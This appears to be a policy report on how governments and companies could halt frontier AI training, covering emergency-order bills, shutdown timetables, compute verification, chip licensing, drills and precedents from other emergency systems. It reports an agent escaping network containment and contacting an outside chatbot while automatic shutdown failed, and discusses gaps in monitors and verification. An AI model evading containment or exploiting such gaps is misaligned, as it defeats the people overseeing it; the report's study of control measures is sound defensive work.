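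The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, although most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the orders as "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, which suggests a power over individual models, not the whole field.

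Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to convince a judge before suspending a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), which cites Politico's original report, the bill would bar every other department and official from suspending one. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control. The government would probably have lost the June dispute under this standard if, as Anthropic says, the dispute involved a few minor vulnerabilities.

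Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. He is right if the government's contested use of export controls counts as an existing power. But judges can act quickly in emergencies, and a company would find it harder to overturn an order that a judge had already approved. The more serious weakness is that the government would have to prove an imminent disaster, which suits a company that wants few interruptions.

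Another Senate proposal is less developed. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the senators hadn't published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

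### How an order would work under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, autonomously committing serious misconduct such as a cyberattack, or evading control.

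Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an independent verification organisation, one of the assessors the act would license, finds that a company's unreleased model can help design a pathogen. The model's safeguards fail, and the company's staff are already using it widely.

1. **By 4 March.** The assessor must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of its finding.
2. **5 March.** The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending the model's internal use and further training. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery.
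3. **15 March.** The company asks for an expedited hearing on the last day it can.
4. **By 14 April.** The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The government has to show adequate evidence, but the official who issued the order also makes the decision.
5. **By 19 April.** The provisional order expires after 45 days. The Secretary issues a final order on 16 April, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company can now challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.
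6. **15 July.** The final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. A renewal lasts at most another 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts in July.

The Secretary has little room for delay near the end of the provisional order. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and can't issue another provisional order on essentially the same facts. If the government decides on 14 April, after the hearing, it has five days to finish the paperwork or the company can resume work.

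The company has to wait for a final order before it can get ordinary court review. Until then, a court can hear only constitutional claims. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order, and judges can overturn it only if it is unreasonable or unlawful. These rules favour speed, and they mean a company could lose 45 days of work without a judge considering the evidence.

The order would be fairly hard to evade. It automatically covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It also binds anyone who knowingly helps the company break it, which should include a cloud provider. A single continuing violation can bring a fine of up to $900 million over 90 days, about the price of 30,000 H100s. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order also faces up to ten years in prison.

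### Why these orders can't stop the whole field

While the company in this example obeys, its competitors can keep training. The Secretary could issue an order against each of them, but each order needs its own evidence about a particular model. Stopping ten developers for a year would take ten provisional orders, up to ten hearings and 40 written findings, one for each final order and each of its three renewals. The government would lose some of those cases if it had good evidence against only two or three of the companies.

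Officials might also want to order a halt because of a danger that doesn't come from any one model. They might conclude that nobody can yet control the next generation of AI, or that competition is making every developer careless. Neither conclusion shows that a particular model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The July text could be read more broadly than its title suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now, but the harm might come much later. Officials could use that wording to stop a training run whose finished model would be dangerous. The company would answer that the word "imminent" must limit the definition somehow, and a court would probably be sympathetic.

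A further problem is that the bill may not cover models still in training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model doesn't count until it passes that amount. Reaching it at full speed takes about 12 days on 100,000 H100s, but only about 20 hours at the largest data centre projected for 2026. The bill also covers developers that have "initiated" such training, which suggests that its sponsors meant to include unfinished models, but Congress should say so plainly.

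The July text would also remove some of the improvised powers the government has now. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the emergency section as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from another order like the June one if officials issued it on those grounds. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary's orders under that act could be unenforceable on the same grounds unless it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

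Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). Such a ban would cover the whole field, but passing it would mean deciding now to stop.

### California, Europe and China

States could act before Congress does. California lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December that would create a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package is only a proposal, and California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't let the state order a halt.

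A state moratorium on a type of research would reach further than an order against one model, but companies could try to move the work to another state. The FRONTIER Act's July text might not have prevented California from imposing such a moratorium. It would have overridden new state obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and a moratorium doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The December revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

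Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet that threshold.

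That notice could give European officials an early view of a training run, but the act exempts military uses and most research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission has considerable leverage because it could cut an American company off from its European customers, but it has no clear power to stop a training run in Texas or even in France.

Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend a service offered to the public. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules expressly exclude research that doesn't lead to a public service. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer supervision of AI safety but doesn't set out a procedure for halting development.

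The Chinese government can probably do more than these statutes provide for. In November 2020 regulators stopped an enormous share offering by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. They could presumably stop a private AI laboratory just as abruptly. It is much less clear whether a regulator could stop a military project. Foreign governments also couldn't tell from China's published law whether a halt there was complete.

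### What a law for a field-wide halt would need

Congress could fill this gap by giving the president a separate standby power to halt a class of activity, such as all training above a set amount of compute. To use it, the president would have to find that continued frontier training posed an unacceptable danger, or that other states had agreed to stop. One order would bind every developer, cloud provider and owner of a large cluster in the country, while existing models could keep running within stated limits.

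Such a power would be far more open to abuse than an order against one model, so it should expire quickly. The halt could reasonably end after 90 days unless Congress passed a law extending it. Automatic expiry is legally safer than letting one chamber cancel the order by a vote, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Courts could review the order quickly while it remained in force.

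The law should also protect cloud companies from customers' lawsuits when they obey a halt order, and let officials lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows the regulator to raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not to lower it. If algorithms become ten times more efficient in a year, a developer could match the capability of today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the act.

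## Stopping the computers and checking that they have stopped

Once an official signs a halt order, the people who run the data centres must check that it is real, find the jobs it covers, stop them and lock away the half-trained models, without cutting off services the order allows. They then have to convince inspectors, and perhaps a rival government, that they have done it.

### From the order to the evidence

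The timetable below is one workable option for a site with 100,000 H100s. Its targets are tight because a cluster of that size could reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours.

| Time since the order arrived | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The site's duty officer | Checks the order's digital signature and calls the issuing agency on a number already on file |
| 20 minutes | Operations staff | List the jobs the order covers and block new ones |
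| 30 minutes | Operations staff, or the cloud company if the developer doesn't respond | Stop the covered jobs, leaving permitted services running |
| 4 hours | The developer's security staff | Lock up every saved copy of the unfinished models |
| 6 hours | A senior executive | Signs a statement of what has stopped and what is still running |
| 24 hours | Government inspectors | Arrive and compare the statement with job records and electricity readings |

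The signature check matters because someone could forge an order to sabotage a competitor. But long checks would be a worse mistake than a brief needless stop. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years costs about 86 cents an hour, so stopping this site needlessly for an hour wastes roughly $86,000 of hardware time. The duty officer should have the authority to stop the jobs as soon as the order passes both checks, without the chief executive's approval.

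Finding the right jobs within 20 minutes takes preparation. Large sites use a program called a scheduler to assign jobs to chips. If every job carries a label such as "training", "evaluation" or "customer service", staff can list the jobs to stop almost immediately. Otherwise they will have to call research teams to find out what each job is. Jobs without a label should stop by default. The order also has to cover borderline cases, such as small experiments and the use of one model to write training data for another.

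Staff can stop a training run at any time, because training software regularly saves checkpoints and an abrupt stop loses only the work since the last one. It is safer to stop the jobs in software first, then reduce power in steps agreed with the grid operator. If staff cut the electricity first, the sudden loss of hundreds of megawatts of demand can disturb the grid.

To keep anyone from resuming the run elsewhere, security staff should encrypt the checkpoints so that opening them takes two keys, one held by the developer and one by the government. Inspectors can record each file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing useful about the weights. A matching hash confirms that the locked copy is intact, but doesn't rule out other copies. Locking checkpoints away is better than deleting them because a developer who expects to get its work back has less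 reason to hide a copy.

Hashes also help with checking permitted services. The operator can keep running models whose hashes are on an approved list, repair the servers and tighten safety filters, but can't swap in new weights. Use by the developer's own staff is harder to control, because the model that answers customers can also write code for its successor. An order that lets inference continue should specify whether employees may use the model for AI research.

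### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own research several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one small case, in which the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

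The July attack on Hugging Face led to a much larger stop. OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, the company's next flagship model. OpenAI had stopped these jobs quickly but needed weeks to work out which ones it could safely restart.

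The August document set time limits for future emergencies. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it covered.

On 20 September an agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In that time, 100,000 H100s at full speed could perform 9 × 10²³ operations, or 9% of a 10²⁵-operation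 limit.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, and OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of its network (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

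In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The company's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends it the job's identification number. When the job next requests output from the model, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the inference software refuses every request from the research jobs it covers.

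This design is well suited to stopping reinforcement learning, which can't continue without new attempts from the model. But pre-training uses existing data and doesn't require the model to generate anything. OpenAI describes Control Room as covering inference workloads, so a halt would probably need a separate command to stop pre-training. Staff would also still have to secure the checkpoints. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system gives the instruction, so a fast switch wouldn't have helped much in September if the instruction had still come hours late.

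### From one company to many

OpenAI chose when to stop, set its own conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. It also expected to resume within days or weeks. A company under a government order might have none of these advantages, and would have more reason to delay or look for exceptions.

OpenAI's competitors didn't have to stop either. In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult.

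Even willing companies would find a simultaneous stop harder. Suppose 20 operators each have a 95% chance of stopping on time, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all of them succeed is only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If each site has a backup that works nine times out of ten when the operator fails, the chance of failure at each site falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that all 20 stop rises to about 90%. The cloud company could be the backup for a developer that rents its chips. If the developer owns them, officials would need an arrangement with somebody else who can shut down the site, such as the electricity supplier.

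The companies would also need a common standard for restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes similar rules for a single national project, where developers would have to argue at formal checkpoints that it is safe to proceed. Either technical staff or leaders could also start an emergency pause. In a halt across many companies, a regulator should assess the documents, because each developer will be under pressure to restart before its rivals.

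### Checking a longer halt

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large clusters follow the rules. Inspectors also have to rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A chip registry helps with hidden sites, but inspectors need other evidence about what happens inside known ones.

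The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it could help check a halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
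| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers check samples of it | Researchers haven't solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report secret training | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
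| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden projects from outside | Other countries may find the evidence hard to verify |

Baker and colleagues expected that people could get around the three technical layers until research made substantial progress. Their proposals also cover only large-scale activity, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but they aren't fully independent of one another. A government that frightens employees out of reporting a violation can probably also frighten them out of admitting it in an interview.

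Inspectors on site could begin with electricity. Suppose the site's 100,000 H100s include 30,000 that serve customers at full power, while the rest sit idle at 100 watts each. Doubling the total to allow for cooling and other equipment, as before, gives an expected load of

(30,000 × 700 + 70,000 × 100) × 2 watts = 56 megawatts.

A reading of 90 megawatts would need an urgent explanation. A reading within 5% of 56 megawatts would look fine, but 5% is 2.8 megawatts, enough for about 2,300 more busy chips. Over 90 days, those chips could perform up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the limit. Power meters can therefore catch a large violation quickly, but they cannot reliably rule out a smaller one that lasts for months.

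OpenAI already has outside assessors on its premises. In November 2026 it announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which work on evaluating or understanding AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes, all of which halt inspectors would need. But the pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than whether chips are idle, and the assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation, whereas halt inspectors would need a legal right to enter.

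### Telling training from inference

Network traffic patterns can suggest that a cluster is training a model, but inspectors need stronger evidence before they accuse a company or reassure a foreign government. They can get it by checking whether the model's weights are changing, since only training changes them.

An operator could keep a sealed record of each request, the model that handled it and the answer. Inspectors would choose some entries at random and rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the answers match, the original chips were probably running the declared model. The comparison isn't always exact, because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation.

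The record also has to account for all the work that the chips could have done, which is harder to establish. Generating a token (a word or part of one) takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and the site reports a trillion tokens a day, the declared work comes to

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations.

The site's 30,000 service chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a day, so the declared work uses only 8% of their capacity. This may not be suspicious, since chips running inference often wait for data from memory. Inspectors can't tell how much of the other 92% was lost to waiting unless they know how efficiently that model can run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list this calculation among the problems researchers still have to solve.

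It may be easier to limit what the chips can do. Barnett and colleagues list limits on the connections between chips as one of the controls that authorities could apply to a whole data centre. Inspectors could have the cables between small groups of chips removed, then check by eye that they are gone. This will become less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Reinforcement learning is also hard to prevent this way, because much of it consists of inference. Chips designed to be bad at training would help, but somebody would have to make and install them first.

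If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the fallback is to turn them off. A government could let companies serve customers from a few closely inspected sites and power down the rest. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, so this need not end its public services if it can move them to the sites that stay open. Inspectors would seal the main electrical switches, install cameras and read the meter themselves. A reading near zero is much easier to interpret than one of 56 megawatts. But an owner might be able to restart a sealed site within hours, so for a long halt, inspectors should also remove some of the networking equipment.

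For a halt in the next year or two, powering down most research sites looks like the best choice. It wastes expensive hardware, but it doesn't depend on anyone finishing the research that Baker and colleagues describe.

### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around a chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. The location checks and network taps described above can take this form. The most powerful version for a halt is the renewable operating licence, which CNAS proposed in 2024.

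In a simple design, the chip sends a request signed with its built-in key. The licensing authority checks that the chip is in good standing and returns a signed licence for a fixed period. The chip verifies the licence, keeps track of the time and stops or slows down when the licence expires. To enforce a halt, the authority stops renewing licences. It doesn't have to reach the chip or persuade its owner, so licences are useful against an operator who ignores an order.

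The length of the permit involves an awkward choice. If 100,000 H100s have 30-day permits that expire at evenly spread times, each chip will run for another 15 days on average after renewals stop. Together they could perform

10²⁰ × 1.3 million seconds = 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is 13 times the 10²⁵ limit. One-day permits would reduce this to about 4.3 × 10²⁴, but a licensing system that failed for a day could then turn off every chip that depended on it. OpenAI accepts a similar risk with Control Room, where a breakdown interrupts one company's research. A worldwide licensing failure might also take down the AI services that hospitals and banks use.

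Monthly permits are a reasonable backup to direct orders to operators, which should be the main way to stop the computers. Permits would still let the authority switch off other people's property remotely, so no single official should control renewals. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a monitoring system can also enforce the rules. Permits can also be tampered with, and owners would have to install them on existing chips.

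### Rehearsing a halt

OpenAI discovered during a real incident that its automatic shutdown didn't work. A drill with a staged alert might have revealed the fault earlier. Drills for a halt should stop actual training jobs, since a discussion around a table won't show whether the shutdown software works.

A regulator could begin with a drill that the company knows about, then hold unannounced ones. Each drill would stop training at a site for two hours. At 86 cents per chip-hour, that would waste about $170,000 of hardware time at a site with 100,000 H100s, where the chips alone cost $3 billion.

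| What the regulator tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| A genuine order arrives at 3 a.m. while the usual duty officer is away | A deputy confirms it within 10 minutes |
| A forged order arrives | Staff reject it and report it |
| The order covers all training | Every labelled training job stops within 30 minutes |
| The test team has planted a training job without a label | Staff find and stop it within an hour |
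| The main stopping system is out of action | The backup stops the jobs within an hour |
| Permitted services must continue | At least 99% of customer requests still succeed |
| Staff must lock up the checkpoints | Inspectors can account for every listed copy within 4 hours |
| Inspectors compare the company's statement with their own readings | They can explain any difference equivalent to more than 1,000 busy chips |
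| Training resumes after the drill | The checkpoints' hashes haven't changed |

A site that fails should fix the problem and repeat the drill within a month. Once individual sites pass, the regulator should send orders to all of them at once, because its own phone lines and inspectors could also fail. Two governments planning a joint halt could also invite each other's inspectors to watch the drills.

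A few successful drills wouldn't prove much. If a site passes ten in a row, the regulator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure. A single site drilling quarterly would need almost 15 years to do that, but 20 sites with similar systems could do it together in nine months.

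## What existing emergency systems teach

Nobody has yet ordered a halt across the AI industry, so evidence of how standby systems perform in an emergency must come from other fields. Governments and exchanges have built systems for oil shortages, epidemics, stock-market crashes and secret nuclear tests. The US government also spent years preparing to ration petrol but never did so.

### Emergency oil stocks

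Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Some governments own the oil, and others require companies to hold it. Occhino (2026) reported in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that publicly held stocks came to more than 1.2 billion barrels in March 2026.

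The IEA's founders wanted a trigger that politics couldn't block. In 1973 any joint response had needed unanimity. They therefore gave the first decision to the agency's staff, according to its official history. If the members' combined oil supply fell by 7%, or was about to, the staff would issue a formal finding. Members then had to cut demand and share their oil within 24 days, unless about three-quarters of the member countries, with at least 60% of the votes, objected.

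By the mid-1990s the IEA had never activated this system and had received only one formal request to do so. The Iranian revolution and the Iran–Iraq war did severe economic damage to members between 1979 and 1981, but the group's shortage never reached 7%. Sweden's own shortage did, and Sweden made the request in 1979. The governing board found too little support for activation and asked the staff to look into the matter, and the shortage then eased. Shortages were also hard to measure, because staff had to estimate how much oil would have arrived without the disruption. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found data errors and misleading stock figures that raised doubts about whether the system would work.

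In 1979 the board improvised instead. It asked members to cut demand by a combined 2 million barrels a day, but the target wasn't binding and countries had no individual shares. The official history attributes the weak results to this. In 1984 members added a more flexible procedure, and they have used joint decisions ever since. Staff estimate the lost supply and the board decides, ideally within a couple of days. Each member then contributes in proportion to its oil consumption.

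| Emergency | Time until the IEA acted | Size of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | 24 weeks | 2.5 million barrels a day |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| Libyan civil war, 2011 | 18 weeks | 60 million barrels |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 5 days, with a second release a month later | 183 million barrels in total |
| War in Iran, 2026 | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

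The IEA acted quickly when an oil supply loss was sudden and obvious, and slowly when the loss was open to dispute. In October 1990, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) complained that the agency had "gone hunting for oil shortage and returned empty-handed". The delay was defensible because Saudi Arabia was replacing much of the missing oil. The agency activated its plan on 17 January 1991, as the Gulf War fighting began, according to an IEA factsheet. In 2011, Libya's production losses built up over months, and oil prices had risen more than 20% in half a year by the time the agency acted, according to Clayton (2012).

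Delivery takes much longer than the decision. In March 2026 members in Asia and Oceania could release oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas needed until the end of the month, an IEA (2026) update said. By mid-October they had released about 330 million barrels, with roughly 100 million still to come, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Over 218 days that averages

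330 million ÷ 218 ≈ 1.5 million barrels a day.

About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. The IEA (2026) called the release of oil reserves a "buffer" and said reopening the strait mattered most. Diesel prices still reached record highs in many countries (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*), though nobody knows how high they would have gone without the release.

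The stocks also need upkeep. GAO's *Congress and DOE Need a Unified Plan to Align Priorities and Investments* (2026) found that the US reserve had met its release orders as they became larger and more frequent, but that a growing maintenance backlog put future releases at risk. GAO also found that the reserve had no up-to-date long-term plan and no target size set by Congress. By October the reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982.

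### The petrol rationing plan that nobody used

The 1975 law that created the US oil reserve also required the president to prepare a plan for rationing petrol. The government already had about 4.8 billion ration coupons in storage, which it had printed in 1974 at a cost on the order of $10 million.

President Carter sent Congress a plan for rationing petrol in early 1979. The House of Representatives rejected it that May, while Californians were queuing for petrol. A law passed later that year made it easier to adopt a plan but harder to use one. The president could start rationing only if a shortage of about 20% was likely to last at least 30 days, and the shortage behind the 1979 queues was far smaller. Carter's second plan became available in the summer of 1980, after Congress declined to vote it down.

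Under that plan, the government would have issued ration rights to the owners of registered vehicles, who could legally sell any they didn't need. To do this, officials would have had to assemble a national list of vehicles from state registers with many outdated entries. A chip registry that relies on old sales records would have much the same problem.

President Reagan preferred to let prices deal with shortages. He lifted the remaining controls on oil prices in January 1981, and his administration abandoned the plan. The government destroyed the coupons in 1984.

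The oil reserve, by contrast, has released more than 500 million barrels since 1985. Selling oil during a shortage is popular, whereas rationing keeps people from having something they want. An AI halt is more like rationing, so officials shouldn't assume a system for one will survive a change of president just because it exists on paper.

### International health emergencies

The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, bind 196 states. Each state must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and must report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO's Director-General then asks a committee of outside experts for advice and decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". With the declaration, the Director-General issues recommendations on, for example, travel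 and screening. These expire after three months unless renewed.

The Director-General declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The first, for swine flu, came within days of the first confirmed cases. Others took much longer:

- Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died.
- The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced another Ebola outbreak in August 2018. The expert committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019.
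- WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The committee was split at its first meeting, and the declaration came on 30 January 2020.

The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency without the approval of the organization's emergency committee. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox even though most of the committee's members were opposed. Giving one official the power to decide makes a fast decision possible but doesn't guarantee it.

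A WHO emergency declaration has limited force because its recommendations aren't binding. After the COVID-19 declaration, many governments closed their borders against WHO's advice, while others did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response in 2021, called February 2020 a lost month. The rules also give governments a reason not to report an outbreak, since doing so may lose them trade and tourism.

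Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". Negotiators discussed but left out an earlier, lower-level alert. The United States rejected the amendments. WHO still depends heavily on what governments choose to report, and AI companies would face a similar temptation to withhold a dangerous test result if reporting it could halt their own work.

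### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These pauses don't apply late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

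The index closed at 2,972 on Friday 6 March 2020, so the first limit for Monday was

2,972 × 0.93 ≈ 2,764.

On Monday 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% within four minutes of the market opening, which automatically stopped trading. Nobody had to meet or judge how serious the situation was. The same limit stopped trading on 12, 16 and 18 March. Prices kept falling after some of these pauses, and on 16 March the index finished 12% down. The pauses were only meant to give traders time to check their positions, and a review by the exchanges found that they had worked as intended. The exchanges now test the system with trading firms every year.

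Stock exchanges took decades to get their limits for halting trading right. They first set them in points instead of percentages. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 554 points and the market closed early, even though the loss was only 7.2%. The limits had become too sensitive because the index had risen so much. A fixed compute limit would have the opposite problem, becoming too lax as algorithms improve.

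China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, and the regulator suspended it within a week. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Because the two limits were so close together, investors apparently rushed to sell before the market reached the second. It closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. AI companies that expected a halt might likewise hurry to finish a training run, which is a reason to keep the time between the warning and the order short.

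### The nuclear test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine haven't, including the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, has built most of the monitoring network anyway. The CTBTO had 340 staff and a budget of $139 million in 2025, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

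The CTBTO's monitoring network looks for seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles or gases. Of 337 planned stations and laboratories, 307 are certified and working. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests and can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Floyd, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). Signatory states receive the data whether or not they have ratified the test-ban treaty. China hasn't ratified it, but the CTBTO certified another station there in 2025 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

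The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best precedent for building halt readiness before anyone agrees to a halt. Rival states have spent almost 30 years and more than $3 billion on it, though several of them have not ratified the treaty. Its data also have other uses, including tsunami warnings, which help it win support. A chip registry could win support similarly if it also helped governments catch smugglers.

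But the system lacks its last step, on-site inspection. Members could send inspectors to resolve ambiguous data, within six days of a request, only if the treaty were in force. In February 2026 Floyd responded to reports of a possible test on 22 June 2020, with a yield in the hundreds of tonnes. He said the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That doesn't settle whether there was one, because such a blast could be too small for the network to detect, and nobody could demand an inspection.

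The CTBTO practises these inspections regardless. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts took part in an exercise in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They had to search about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, and the exercise cost N$150 million, or roughly US$9 million (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The previous exercise on this scale was in 2014, so many of that year's inspectors will have changed jobs or retired.

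### What went with speed, and what with delay

| System | What starts it | Delay on record | Who bears the cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A 7% fall in a public index | Almost none | Traders, for 15 minutes |
| Oil stocks | A joint decision by members | 4 days to 24 weeks | Stockholders, who must refill the reserve |
| Health declarations | WHO's Director-General | Days to almost a year | Mainly countries with the outbreak |
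| Test-ban inspections | A vote by members, once the treaty is in force | Not yet available | The country under inspection |
| Petrol rationing | The president, in a shortage of about 20% | Never used | Every driver |

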